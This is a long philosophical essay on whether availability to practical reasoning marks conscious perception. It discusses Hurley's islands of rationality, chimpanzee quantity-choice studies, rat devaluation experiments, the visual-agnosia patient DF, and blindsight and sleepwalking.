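Like "action", "practical reasoning" can be stretched in the action-space account until it covers everything. If it only means selecting an output based on a target and a reading, thermostats do it, and the account is too liberal again. The account becomes too conservative again if practical reasoning means thinking "I want that fruit, the branch will bear me, so I'll climb", because only a creature with concepts could reason this way. The account needs a kind of reasoning between these two.

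Ward, Roberts and Clark describe a creature that can plan around a piece of fruit but can't generalise. They intend it as an example of reasoning without concepts, but they don't show that it has more than a habit. Susan Hurley had already offered an answer in *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003), which her *Making sense of animals* (2006) merges with her reply to two critics.

### Islands of practical rationality

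Hurley thinks that an animal can have its own reasons for acting in one kind of situation without being able to use similar reasons in another. She calls such limited abilities "islands of practical rationality". Suppose a monkey has seen monkey A dominate B and B dominate C. Without ever seeing A and C together, she treats A as dominant over C, and she uses this whether she is seeking food, looking for an ally or avoiding conflict. The same monkey might be unable to infer that tree A has more fruit than tree C from A having more than B and B more than C. The ability may have evolved just for the situations where it was most useful. Hurley claims only that this is possible, but she notes that primates need intensive training to make such inferences about objects in the laboratory, whereas in the wild they make them about one another from a young age.

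The monkey fails Evans's generality constraint because she can't apply the pattern of inference she uses for her companions to trees. Hurley still counts her as acting for reasons because her goals and perceptions combine, so that a change in either one alone changes what she does. Hurley calls this a coarse kind of recombination. The monkey recombines whole goals with whole means, whereas someone with concepts can also recombine the parts within a single thought. This is the most useful idea in Hurley's papers for the action-space account, because it explains how a creature could reason and still fail the generality constraint.

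Hurley also objects to treating reasons for action as reasons for believing that one should act. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend and then her child falls ill. She has a reason to go and a reason to stay, and both remain reasons whichever she chooses. If they were evidence for "I should go" and "I should stay", at least one would be misleading. So even if reasons for belief require concepts, as McDowell thinks, it doesn't follow that reasons for action do. This removes one argument against reasons without concepts, but it doesn't show that any creature has such reasons.

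Hurley admits that combining goals with perceptions can't be enough, because even a thermostat does this in a simple way. Its behavior depends on both the weather and its setting. But she thinks a thermostat can't make a mistake. If it heats a room that is already hot, we could say that it is pursuing its target badly, but its dispositions also allow us to say that it is pursuing another target well. For an animal to have its own reasons, there must be a difference between choosing the wrong means to one end and choosing the right means to another. Hurley thinks evolutionary history helps to supply this difference. If natural selection shaped a monkey's foraging for finding food, a monkey that keeps searching an empty tree is making a mistake.

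But a thermostat has a purpose too, since somebody designed it to control the temperature, and we say that a faulty one has gone wrong. Hurley therefore also requires that the control be fairly complex and flexible. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* explains the five layers of control she distinguished in 2008. The simplest system acts, waits for feedback and adjusts. A faster one predicts the feedback from its own output instead of waiting for it. At the third layer, the association also runs backwards, so that perceiving a movement can prompt the system to copy it. A system with the fourth layer can hold back a movement and keep track of the fact that it is doing so. At the fifth, it can run through situations it isn't in until it finds one that would achieve its goal, and then act to bring that situation about, which is a kind of planning. An animal might be able to plan in this way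 for some activities and not for others, and these activities might have few connections with one another, as islands would require.

Hurley is "inclined to say" that complex control and a natural function are enough for the possibility of mistake, but she doesn't say how complex the control must be, and she admits she has no conclusive argument. She argues that concepts wouldn't help. A man with a full set of concepts might draw the inference about people but not about trees. His concepts don't settle whether he has made a mistake about trees or is correctly following a rule that applies only to people. That seems right, and it means nobody can dismiss the monkey's reasons on this ground without also doubting the man's. But it doesn't explain what would make either of them mistaken.

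Hurley's critics questioned the vocabulary of reasons more than the claims about monkeys. Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees that there is a wide range of cases between intentional agents and creatures of stimulus and response, but doubts that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by what someone wants and perceives, is the right way to describe them. Godfrey-Smith (2003), in *Folk Psychology Under Stress*, points out that philosophers haven't settled whether such explanations aim to describe how a mind is causally organised. Hurley replies that they needn't match the mechanism. If an animal's neural networks turned out to be reliable but very hard to interpret, she wouldn't conclude that the animal was irrational.

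This may be a good defence of animal rationality, but it works less well in a theory of consciousness. Whether there is something it is like to be a monkey surely doesn't depend on whether anyone finds it helpful to explain her behaviour in terms of reasons. Hurley insists that facts about interpretation are real facts, but the action-space account still needs a difference in the monkey herself, and the layers of control are a more promising place to look for one than our success in interpreting her.

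Hurley also sets consciousness aside in these papers. She holds that whatever a person consciously perceives must be available to them as a reason for acting, but not that every reason must be conscious. A man who never opens letters from his bank may have his own reason for this and hide it from himself. If so, a creature could reason on one of Hurley's islands without feeling anything. Ward, Roberts and Clark need the stronger claim that direct availability to practical reasoning is *sufficient* for experience. They could reply that the man's hidden reason isn't available in their sense, because he can't use it when planning other things. That reply is plausible for a person but risky for a monkey whose reasons are available only on one island.

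The dispute may be only about the word "concept". In *Concept Pluralism, Direct Perception, and the Fragility of Presence*, Noë treats concepts as skills of access to what there is, and thinks that people use them in perceiving and acting as well as in judging. His example is a dog walker who shortens the leash, without deliberating, as another dog approaches. He has said he meant to lower the bar for having concepts, not to raise the bar for perceiving. Hurley and Roberts both regard the choice of word as a matter of notation. If we called the monkey's abilities rudimentary concepts, we would still have to explain what the monkey has that a thermostat lacks.

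People's reasoning is patchy too, which is a reason not to demand complete generality. In a test devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and must say which to turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but 90 to 95 per cent of people get it wrong, including people with training in logic. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that people do much better when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, so that breaking it is cheating. Hurley doesn't infer that people lack concepts, because what they say on other occasions shows that they have the general ability and aren't using it. We have no such evidence for a monkey, which is one reason it is so hard to tell whether she can reason outside her island.

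### Sheba and the sweets

Hurley's main experimental example concerns a chimpanzee called Sheba. Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to Quantity*, trained two chimpanzees to choose between two amounts of candy, each between one and six pieces. The amount the chooser pointed to went to the other chimpanzee, and the chooser received the other amount, so she had to point to the smaller amount to get the larger. Neither animal could do this consistently. Both preferred to point to the larger amount and so kept receiving the smaller.

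Boysen had also taught Sheba the numerals 1 to 4. Hurley reports that when the experimenters put numerals in the dishes instead of candy, Sheba immediately started choosing the smaller number, well above chance and without further training. When they brought the candy back, she pointed to the larger amount again.

The result didn't depend on the other chimpanzee's presence. Boysen, Berntson, Hannan and colleagues (1996) ran a version in which the experimenters removed whatever the chooser selected. The animals again failed with candy, and all of them immediately switched to choosing the smaller numeral when numerals replaced the candy.

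On Hurley's reading, pointing at candy is rather like walking towards it, which a hungry animal does whether or not it helps. She takes the numerals to have been scaffolding that made a reason available to Sheba, but only when Sheba was working with numerals. Boysen and her colleagues instead proposed that the sight of candy triggered a strong response that interfered with Sheba's choice, and that the symbols overrode this response. Vlamings and colleagues (2006) likewise treat the task as a test of inhibition, one that researchers have also given to macaques, tamarins and lemurs, among others. If this is right, Sheba may have had the reason all along but been unable to act on it when she saw candy.

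The speed of Sheba's success with numerals seems to favour interference. She could hardly have followed the rule immediately unless she had already learned it with candy. Hurley contrasts her with three-year-olds who, in a similar task, had to point to an empty box to get the chocolate in another. The children did better with an artificial pointer than with a finger, but not from the first trial, and they seemed not to have learned the rule beforehand. Hurley could still say that Sheba had stored the rule but that it was not available to her as a reason when she saw candy. That explanation, however, would be very similar to the interference one.

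Other results favour scaffolding. Replacing the candy with rocks didn't help the chimpanzees significantly, although rocks are presumably not tempting. In *Overcoming response bias using symbolic representations of number by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson (1999) also offered mixed pairs of a numeral and candy. If the difficulty were resisting candy, it should be worst when the alternative is only a numeral. Yet on average the chimpanzees scored above chance on mixed pairs, about as well as with two numerals, whereas they scored below chance with two amounts of candy. Individual results varied considerably. According to Hurley, three of the chimpanzees did as well on mixed pairs as on numerals, while the other two performed at chance, one favouring candy and the other numerals. She adds that later work with mixed pairs gave different results.

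So the experiments don't decide between the two readings, and Hurley doesn't claim that they do. On either reading, Sheba could choose where to point based on what it would get her when she saw numerals, but not when she saw candy. This illustrates how uneven practical reasoning can be. But she is a poor example of reasoning without concepts, because a numeral 3 can stand for three of anything, and she had learned to use numerals through long training. A critic could reasonably say that she succeeded only where she had something like a concept of number. The monkey who understands rank but not fruit would be a better example, if such monkeys exist.

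### Grasping a reason as a reason

If acting for reasons requires grasping them *as* reasons, even a creature that suits its actions to its goals may not be acting for reasons. On the usual version of this requirement, as described in Starzak and Schlicht's *Can affordances be reasons?* (2023), the agent must be aware of the reason as her own, understand that it counts in favour of the action, and be able to deliberate with it. The requirement has some appeal. As Daniel Dennett says, there are reasons why trees spread their branches, but they aren't the tree's reasons. Termites build elaborate castles without representing why the castles have that shape, whereas Gaudí had reasons for building the Sagrada Família as he did. An ability to grasp reasons as reasons would explain this difference.

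It would also exclude much of what people do. Starzak and Schlicht borrow Arruda and Povinelli's example of a professional footballer who has a reason for dribbling to the left of a defender but doesn't pause to endorse it. They also cite evidence that people often make up their explanations afterwards, so that the reasons they sincerely give aren't what moved them. Thinking about one's reasons can also change them. In Hurley's example, a good person jumps into a river to save a drowning child because the child is drowning. If she jumped because she wanted to be virtuous and had concluded that virtue required it, we would think less of her.

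These examples show that people can act for a reason without reflecting on it, but not that a creature *incapable* of reflecting could do so. Ward (2025) relies on this distinction in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*. He imagines himself and Nelly, a dog, both looking at a donut on his desk. Both see that they could eat it, but Ward can ask whether eating it is really a good idea, and Nelly, like McDowell's dog, can't. On Ward's view, what he sees gives him reasons in the full sense because he *could* reflect on it, even if he doesn't. The footballer could reflect too, so he isn't a counterexample.

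A defender of the action-space account can distinguish acting for a reason from being able to criticise that reason. Nelly does the first if she eats the donut because she is hungry and it is food, and would have left it if either had been different. This distinction is a better response than objecting that an unused capacity can't affect how someone acts, since the account itself explains the train passenger's experience by a readiness to plan that she isn't using. Ward allows that there may be "a legitimate sense" in which the sight of the donut gives Nelly reasons to act, and Hurley distinguishes thinner from richer senses of having a reason. The action-space account needs only a thin sense, and, as Hurley says, it would beg the question to insist that Nelly has no reasons unless she conceptualises them as reasons.

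Starzak and Schlicht try to explain the thin sense by asking whether affordances can be reasons. They favour the view that reasons are facts, not mental states. If a doctor tells Mathilde to fast for twenty-four hours because she is having an operation, that one fact about the operation can justify her fasting, motivate her to do it, and explain why she turned down a dinner invitation. An affordance might also be a fact of this sort. Whether a cup is graspable depends on the size of someone's hand, but it is still an objective fact.

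We can explain what a bacterium does by what its surroundings afford, without crediting it with any psychology. This works less well for more capable creatures, because they could do many things at any moment, and the fact that an action was possible doesn't explain why they did it. Some philosophers reply that certain affordances invite or even demand action, as a door handle does when we want to go in. Starzak and Schlicht object that this makes the agent too passive. A letter box and a litter bin may afford much the same movements, and someone who wants to post a letter has to know which is which. An agent must stand in some cognitive relation to an affordance for it to motivate her.

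Instead of endorsement, Starzak and Schlicht require only what Arruda and Povinelli call a "directed relationship", which can rest on acquired skills and habits. To keep it from applying to everything, they suggest that the agent must have learned to act as she does, since learning involves repeating what turns out well from her own point of view and changing what doesn't. This is attractive, but Arruda and Povinelli designed the relation for agents like the footballer, who could state his reasons if asked and wouldn't be surprised by them. Nelly can't state hers, so only the learning requirement limits where the relation applies. Starzak and Schlicht leave open whether every kind of learning is enough. It probably isn't, since a thermostat that adjusts its timing to its owner's routine learns in a sense, and so does an animal that merely gets used to a repeated noise.

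Perception might give Nelly the relation to an affordance that she needs. Nanay argues in *Action-oriented Perception* that an agent can't even begin to perform an action on an object without representing the object as something she can perform it on. To reach for a cup, she must represent her hand arriving at the cup as a result of her action, which she couldn't do without representing the cup as reachable. By "reachable" he means roughly that an attempt to reach it would succeed in enough of the possible situations close to the actual one. An agent needn't understand this complicated definition, just as someone can tell parabolas from other curves without knowing the definition of a parabola. Animals and toddlers act, so Nanay concludes that they too perceive things as edible or climbable, even if they have no beliefs.

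Booth gives a case that also separates seeing what one can do from knowing what a thing is. Someone might know that a glass anemone is a paperweight but be unable to see where to put his fingers to lift it. He has the concept of a paperweight without seeing the basic possibility, which is the reverse of Ben's situation with the grenade. Neither case proves that seeing something as liftable or throwable involves no concepts.

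Nanay's states can't mark the threshold by themselves, because he thinks they are often unconscious, especially during familiar actions. Reasoning may also fail to change them. If someone throws a beach ball at a person behind a sheet of plexiglass, she may reach out to catch it although she knows that she can't. Nanay infers that she perceives the ball as catchable, since a belief would have changed in light of what she knows. This is a good argument that she perceives the possibility, but her reaching, like Sheba's pointing at the candy, is a poor example of practical reasoning. Perceiving that one could do something provides material for reasoning, but a creature might have that material and still be able to do little reasoning with it.

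### Is rationality added to perception, or does it transform it?

Ward, Roberts and Clark apply one requirement to people and animals alike, which assumes that both grasp what they can do in much the same way. Ward complicates this assumption in a later paper, where he defends a "transformative" view of human rationality, on which reasoning changes people's perceptual and practical skills themselves. Following Matthew Boyle, he contrasts this with "additive" views, on which people have the same skills as other animals and can also reason.

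His target is Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that skilled coping with the world is a basic ability we share with animals and infants, and that thinking only interferes with it. Dreyfus cites the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, whose throwing got worse when he started attending to how he threw. Dreyfus concluded that thinking must bring in a different kind of content from the kind that guided Knoblauch when he played well. Ward agrees with McDowell on a simpler explanation, that Knoblauch saw the same possibilities in both cases but let them guide him when he played well and stopped to think about them when he played badly. On this view, saying that a perception has conceptual structure just means that it is the sort of thing one could think about.

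Ward thinks defenders of the additive view also have no obvious answer to McDowell's question of how a perception without conceptual content could be a reason for a judgement. The transformative view avoids the problem, but its defenders have to explain how growing up among people who give and ask for reasons changes what a child perceives. Ward looks to psychologists such as Jerome Bruner and Cecilia Heyes for this explanation, which he presents as work in progress. It isn't clear what evidence would show that the child's perception had changed, and not just what she could do with it.

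If Ward is right, it is misleading to say without qualification that conscious perceivers grasp their possibilities nonconceptually. Nelly would, but in an adult the same kind of grasp would have a conceptual form. The action-space account could survive this, because Ward thinks that the skills of people and other animals belong to one genus. Both could be poised over an action space, even if only people's skills had conceptual structure. But the account would then need to describe what they share, and Ward helps less with this. He says that the sight of the donut might "impel" Nelly to eat, and he contrasts responding to reasons with being pushed about by causes and impulses. But a lamp also impels a light-seeking toy, so Nelly must be doing more than being impelled if she is to count as conscious for the reason the account gives.

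He also rejects the "deflationist" view that reasoning is just more of the embodied skill that animals have, arguing that it would make a mathematician at a blackboard too much like a moth at a lightbulb. The objection seems fair in the case of mathematicians, but many abilities fall between a moth's and a mathematician's, and Hurley's proposal about whole goals and whole means is at least an attempt to describe them.

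*Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* raises a related problem for the action-space account. The account explains perception by a grasp of possible actions, but it doesn't explain what gives that grasp its content. Hurley called this kind of oversight the Myth of the Giving, by analogy with the Myth of the Given. Philosophers who ask how a perception can be about a cup tend to take for granted that an intention can be about one. She proposed that perceptions and intentions arise together from the same circuits of control. The criticism is fair whether or not her proposal works, because "she grasps that she could eat it" doesn't fully explain what an animal perceives unless we also know what makes eating, rather than some other movement, the thing she grasps.

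### Telling reasoning from fixed response

An animal can't tell us why it did something, so we have to judge from what it does. Nanay says that reaching for a ball differs from a knee-jerk reflex because the person reaching could hold back, and because her movement varies with how she takes the ball to be flying. These differences rule out reflexes, but a well-trained habit can also vary with the circumstances, so we need more evidence to show that an animal reasons, even in a limited context.

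One mark of practical reasoning is that the animal weighs several goals. The evidence would be more convincing if the animal accepted some danger for a large meal but not for a small one, and shifted that balance as it grew hungrier, in combinations it hadn't met in training. It isn't enough that hunger turns on one routine and fear another, since the toy with a battery gauge switches routines in the same way. Another mark is that the animal tries a different means when one is blocked. A chimpanzee that fetches a stick when it can't reach a fruit by hand shows this better than a beetle that keeps walking into the same wall. Hurley describes an agent who can "try, err, and try again", and Michael Tomasello and Josep Call add that such an agent can use one kind of behaviour for different ends.

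An animal should also stop doing something that no longer brings a reward. Experimenters can test this by arranging for an action to prevent a reward that would otherwise arrive. An animal that associates a place with food will salivate there, and will keep salivating even if this makes the experimenter withhold the food. Rats likewise keep approaching the place where food used to arrive, even when approaching makes them lose it. But they press a lever less when pressing no longer produces food. Hurley reports that Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson conclude that pressing can be an intentional action and approaching isn't. In their view, an intentional action must depend both on whether the animal wants the outcome and on its information about whether the action will produce it.

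To test whether an animal's behavior depends on wanting the outcome, experimenters make the outcome less desirable. In the classic 1981 experiment, Christopher Adams and Dickinson gave rats one kind of food for pressing a lever and another kind for free. They then made one of the foods repellent by following it with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but no food. Rats that had come to dislike the food they had earned by pressing now pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. Rats pressing only out of habit would have carried on, and these rats couldn't have learned during the test that pressing had bad results, because no food arrived. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they now felt about the food.

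Hurley notes a complication in later experiments by Bernard Balleine and Dickinson. After sugar had become associated with nausea, rats were immediately less inclined to approach the place where it arrived, but they pressed the lever for it less only after they had encountered the sugar again. Adams and Dickinson had earlier paired food with illness repeatedly, so their rats had already had the chance to find it unpleasant. The marks of reasoning therefore don't all appear together, even within one rat. Approaching responds at once to a change in what the food is worth but not to a change in what approaching achieves, while pressing responds to what it achieves but is slow to reflect what the food is worth.

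Another suggestive finding is that the rat has to taste the sugar again before its dislike affects its lever pressing. If experience comes first, the rat discovers that the sugar tastes nasty and changes its plans as a result. On the action-space account, the sugar's tasting nasty to the rat partly consists in that taste being available to those plans. The experiment can't distinguish between these views, because both predict that the rat will press less afterwards.

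## Do patients and sleepwalkers confirm the proposed difference between conscious and unconscious seeing?

A rat that stops pressing a lever for sugar can't report whether it consciously tasted the sugar, but people can report what they experience. People with a few kinds of brain damage can use what their eyes detect while sincerely denying that they see it. If the action-space account is right, what these people detect should guide some of their movements but not enter their planning unless someone prompts them. Proponents of the account think this happens, and they rest much of their case on it.

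### DF and the slot

Carbon monoxide poisoning damaged DF's brain in 1988 and left her with visual form agnosia. She could still see colours and recognise objects by touch, but she could no longer tell a triangle from a circle by looking. Yet she got around cluttered rooms easily. When an examiner held up a pencil, she couldn't say which way it pointed, but she turned her hand the right way as she reached for it.

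David Milner, Melvyn Goodale and their colleagues turned these observations into experiments, which Milner reviews in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (2017). They set a large slot in an upright disc at a different angle on each trial. DF's descriptions of the angle bore little or no relation to the real one, and she couldn't match it by turning a handheld card without reaching. But she posted the card into the slot without difficulty, and video recordings showed her hand turning correctly as soon as she began to reach. They also gave her blocks that differed in width but had the same surface area. When she reached for a block, she opened her finger and thumb further for wider ones, as healthy people do. When she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb without picking it up, the gap was unrelated to the width.

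Goodale and Milner explained this with the two-visual-streams hypothesis. Signals leave the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, by two main routes. The ventral stream runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe and serves recognition, memory and conscious perception. The dorsal stream runs to the parietal lobe and guides movements as they happen. DF had lost a ventral area needed for seeing shapes, but most of her dorsal stream still worked. She could hold irregular, flat shapes securely but couldn't tell them apart. RV, a patient with damage to both parietal lobes, could tell the same shapes apart, but she put her fingers in the wrong places when she picked them up, and they often slipped.

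Goodale and Milner compare the two visual streams to an operator in Texas and a rover on Mars. The operator picks out an interesting rock on a screen and tells the rover to fetch it, and the rover computes how to move its gripper. Ward, Roberts and Clark like this comparison because it links conscious vision with choosing what to do and leaves the control of limbs to something else. They therefore expect DF to say that she would have to try a new action with the slot to find out whether she could do it. Her successes over years of testing have taught her that she is good at such tasks, and she has found ways to prompt herself, but she can't tell that she is good at them by looking at the slot.

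They don't cite an experiment in which anyone asked DF such a question, but there is some indirect support. Schenk and Milner, in *Concurrent visuomotor behaviour improves form discrimination*, found that DF told forms apart better when she was acting at the same time, as one would expect if she learns about a shape partly from what her hand does. DF also sees the slot's colour and is poised to sort the slot by colour but not by angle, so the account has to apply to each feature separately. That seems reasonable, since the account already explains each aspect of how a thing looks by a different set of abilities.

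DF's performance after a delay is better evidence that the information doesn't reach her planning. When she saw a block, waited two seconds and then reached as if it were still there, her grip no longer varied with its width. Healthy people's grip still did after 30 seconds. Planning often concerns what to do in a minute or an hour, so it can't make much use of information that disappears this fast. The limit may not hold for every task, because DF coped with a delay as well as healthy people in some conditions of a later posting experiment. Milner and his colleagues also explain the failure in a way that doesn't help the account. They think DF couldn't use a memory of how the block looked because she had never perceived its width. If so, the earlier worry about blindsight applies to DF too, and she can't plan with the width because she didn't see it.

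*Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* reports that DF could grasp objects well but was bad at choosing the part that would let her use them, as one must with a hammer. This suits the account, because she was sensitive to one affordance, graspability, but couldn't fit her grip to a purpose. However, someone who can't recognise a hammer wouldn't know which end to hold anyway, so this difficulty may be a result of her agnosia and not separate evidence that the affordance failed to reach her plans.

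DF has also lost more than the comparison with the rover suggests. When posting a T-shaped object into a T-shaped hole, she succeeded about half the time, and when she failed she was nearly always out by about 90 degrees. She could apparently use one line of the T but not combine two. She also couldn't fit her hand to a transparent disc with three finger holes. Milner infers that the dorsal stream needs help from the ventral stream with complicated movements. So DF has lost some of her ability to guide her hand, as well as the connection between that ability and her planning.

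### Does DF depend on touch?

Thomas Schenk has questioned whether vision accurately guides DF's hand at all. For *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012), he showed her a cylinder in a mirror and had her reach behind the mirror to where it appeared to be. She opened her hand to suit its width when a matching cylinder stood there, but did very badly when nothing was there. Schenk concluded that she relies on touch, which lets her correct for her poor vision of an object's size each time she closes her hand on it. She gets no such help when she only has to describe the object.

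Whitwell, Milner and colleagues tested this in *DF's Visual Brain in Action*. The cylinder behind the mirror was always 4.8 centimetres wide, while the one DF saw was sometimes narrower and sometimes wider, so touch could no longer tell her the width of what she was looking at. She still opened her hand further for cylinders that looked wider. The table compares her with 24 healthy women, showing how many millimetres the gap between finger and thumb grew for each extra millimetre of visible width.

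| Task | DF | Average of healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cylinder in plain view | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Picking up a hidden cylinder that matched the one in the mirror | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Picking up a hidden cylinder that never changed | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Picking up blocks of equal area | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Showing a cylinder's width with finger and thumb | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| Showing a block's width with finger and thumb | 0.06 | 0.95 |

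The last row is the fairest test of what DF can judge because the blocks differ only in shape, whereas wider cylinders are also bigger overall, which gives her another clue. When the experimenters let her pick up each block straight after judging its width, her judgements didn't improve, although Schenk's explanation suggests they should have. Whitwell and colleagues think she failed in Schenk's experiment because closing one's hand on empty air is a kind of mime, and people mime a grasp by relying on how the object looks to them. In support of this, Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues (2015) found in *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* that grasps start to resemble mimes when people get no feedback from touch.

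This is a good reply to the claim that DF needs touch to tell her how wide things are, but it doesn't show that her grasping is normal. All her figures for grasping are below the healthy average. None was reliably different from it, but comparing one patient with 24 other people can easily miss a moderate difference. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, who defend the hypothesis, accept in their review *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (2014) that she has a modest deficit in grasping and some damage to her dorsal stream. Hesse and Schenk, in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery* (2013), describe a significant impairment when she reaches for things away from the centre of her vision.

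The disagreement is now mostly about why DF can do what she does. Ganel and Goodale, in *Still holding after all these years*, maintain that she shows a real dissociation between action and perception. Schenk proposes instead that she does well at any task, perceptual or not, that depends on where things are relative to her hand, and badly at tasks that depend on where they are relative to one another. But Schenk's own results confirm that she grasps ordinary objects skilfully when she can touch them. The action-space account needs little more than this and the fact that she can't say how wide the objects are. If Schenk's proposal were right, though, the account would lose some support, because the two streams would no longer be independent evidence that conscious vision is vision for planning.

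### Blindsight as guessing or as faint sight

Blindsight patients have lost much more than the sight of shapes. The most studied patient, GY, was eight when a road accident destroyed nearly all the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain. He says he lost all his vision to the right, and as a boy he walked into lamp-posts. In a typical test, a black circle flashes during one of two short intervals, and he has to say which. When he has to say which way something moved, he is right almost every time in some conditions.

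The usual view is that GY detects these things without any awareness of them. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips argues that GY sees them consciously, but so poorly and strangely that he doesn't call it seeing. The argument relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can detect a thing from how willing she is to say she has detected it. Her sensitivity, *d′*, is the difference between the signal's average strength when the thing is there and when it isn't, measured in standard deviations of the signal's random variation. Her criterion is how strong the signal has to be before she says yes.

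Suppose a patient has a *d′* of 1.5 and a criterion two standard deviations above the neutral point, which lies halfway between the average signals with and without a target. She will say yes on only about 11 per cent of the trials with a target. But if she has to say which of two intervals contained the target, she can pick the one with the stronger signal, and she will be right about 86 per cent of the time. She would seem to have blindsight, although a single weak signal explains all her answers. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's criterion was about this strict, at roughly two, when he had to say yes or no, and close to zero when he chose between intervals.

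If the criterion is responsible, patients should report more when the question changes, and they do. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth showed GY bright spots and told him to press a button when he saw something. He hardly ever pressed it for spots in his blind field. When they told him to press it when he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of the same area. He has compared what he experiences to "a black shadow moving on a black background". This sight seems very limited. He could tell red from blue 92 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent, no better than guessing, when he kept his eyes closed until the colour was on the screen. Phillips suggests that GY notices sudden events that stand out to different degrees, and doesn't see colours at all.

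Patients' own descriptions can't settle the question. *Visual experience and blindsight*, a methodological review, notes that the literature's many remarks about what patients still experience often contradict one another.

### Why do the patients need prompting?

Ward, Roberts and Clark rely most on the patients' need for prompting. The standard example is a thirsty patient who doesn't reach for a glass of water in her blind field. Phillips thinks this is fanciful, since these patients can't make out anything as complex as a glass. More importantly, a strict criterion would explain their inaction as well as their denials, because nobody reaches for a glass if she doesn't think there is one. And patients sometimes do act without a cue. TN, a man with damage to both sides of his brain, walked down a corridor unaided and avoided the obstacles in it. Phillips adds that we consciously hear the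 hum of a computer fan without doing anything about it.

The action-space account can treat the fan like the fields outside the train, since a person who hears the hum is ready to turn the fan off if it starts to annoy her. The point about the criterion is more serious because it gives a different reason why the patients wait for a prompt, namely that they might not trust a faint experience.

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that this doesn't explain the most carefully controlled results. Navindra Persaud and colleagues showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He still reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and only 3 per cent on the blind side. Phillips answers that people can do equally well at a task by using very different experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell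 from a traffic light's position that it means stop, and someone who can't see shapes can tell from its colour. If GY's experiences on the two sides differ this much, he may well apply a different criterion to each.

But Persaud's team also let GY bet on his answers. He bet high as often on the blind side as on the sighted side, so he wasn't generally more cautious there, but his bets matched his right and wrong answers less well. He knew he was doing well overall but was worse at telling when he was. This is the most useful finding about blindsight for the action-space account because, on that account, patients lack insight into when their abilities are available. The difference is still only one of degree, since GY's bets on the blind side seem to have been somewhat better than chance. Michel and Lau also think that if he merely had unfamiliar experiences, he should have learned to read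 them after so many years of practice.

Phillips and his critics Michel and Lau interpret the same data differently. When a patient called SL could only answer "seen" or "guessed", she said she was guessing. Given four levels to choose from, she described some of her experiences as weak, and Phillips notes that she did no better than chance when she reported none. He takes this to show that her successes depended on faint sight. Michel and Lau object that she was at chance on four of the five tasks even though she reported some awareness more than half the time, so her awareness can't have given her much information about the features she had to identify. They allow that GY and others sometimes experience something in the blind field, but deny that this experience explains how well the patients can tell one stimulus from another.

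GY's results with stationary targets raise a further difficulty. In theory, someone's *d′* for choosing between two intervals should be √2 times her *d′* for saying yes or no. Azzopardi and Cowey found that this held for GY when the targets moved, but when they were stationary, he was better at choosing between intervals than the theory predicts. Phillips accepts their suggestion that GY's criterion shifts from trial to trial, which would make his yes-or-no answers look less sensitive than they are. Michel and Lau accept this too, but think the criterion shifts because GY has no experience to anchor it. They also think there may be a *perceptual* criterion, a level that activity in the visual system must reach before the person experiences anything. If so, a strict criterion could cause blindness, not just reluctance to report.

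Phillips's theory is simpler, but Michel and Lau explain the bets better. GY is not a clear case of perception without experience, at least for moving or high-contrast stimuli.

If Phillips is right that GY experiences the targets, but they don't reach his planning without a prompt, then the action-space account is false, since it identifies experience with unprompted availability to planning. Its defenders would do better to say that the targets do reach his planning, but weakly. As with the grey dots in the Hermann grid, GY could be implicitly poised to pick out a target while judging that there isn't one. This would save the account, but blindsight would no longer be evidence for it. If someone can be poised to pick out something while denying that it is there, then neither her denial nor her failure to act shows that she isn't poised to do so.

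### Monkeys that call a target a blank

In 1995 Cowey and Stoerig published an experiment with monkeys that had no primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. The monkeys could locate targets in the affected half of their vision by touching them. But when they had also learned to make a separate response on trials without a target, they gave that response to the same sort of targets in the affected half, which is about as close as a monkey can come to reporting that it sees nothing.

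The monkey evidence is open to the same doubt as the human evidence. The monkeys had to choose a location in one task and could respond "no target" in the other, so a strict criterion for reporting a target might explain the difference. Michel and Lau cite later work by Masatoshi Yoshida and Tadashi Isa, who found that monkeys with this kind of damage also do better at choosing between alternatives than their yes-or-no answers predict. This makes the monkeys more like GY, but it also means that the argument about the shifting criterion applies to them.

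The monkeys pose a special problem for the action-space account. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in a passage that Phillips quotes, say that unseen stimuli never lead human patients to act spontaneously, even after long training, but do lead monkeys to. If a monkey spontaneously uses what it detects on its blind side to get what it wants, the account seems to imply that it sees consciously there, but its "blank" responses suggest that it doesn't. A defender could say that the monkey is acting from a trained habit and that the information still isn't available for planning. To show this, experimenters would have to test whether the monkey can use a blind-side target for a new purpose, or ignores it once the reward has lost its value.

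### Sleepwalkers

Sleepwalkers find their way around the house, and some have driven cars or attempted mechanical repairs. They seem to perceive what their surroundings allow them to do and to use that information to reach a goal. If they experience nothing, then availability to practical reasoning isn't enough for consciousness. Bermúdez and Macpherson had already raised this problem for theories that connect experience with action.

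Ward, Roberts and Clark consider three answers. Perhaps the sleepwalker is conscious and forgets it afterwards. This is supported by the fact that people woken from sleepwalking also remember little of the next few minutes, when they are presumably conscious. Or perhaps she isn't conscious, and doesn't meet the account's conditions because she pursues a single goal inflexibly. Someone wiping kitchen surfaces in her sleep might not respond to the darkness of the room, the cleanness of the surfaces, a long-lost ring on the table, or a worried relative talking to her. They prefer the third answer, that she is somewhere in between and has conscious experience in proportion to how far what she perceives can combine with her other goals and plans.

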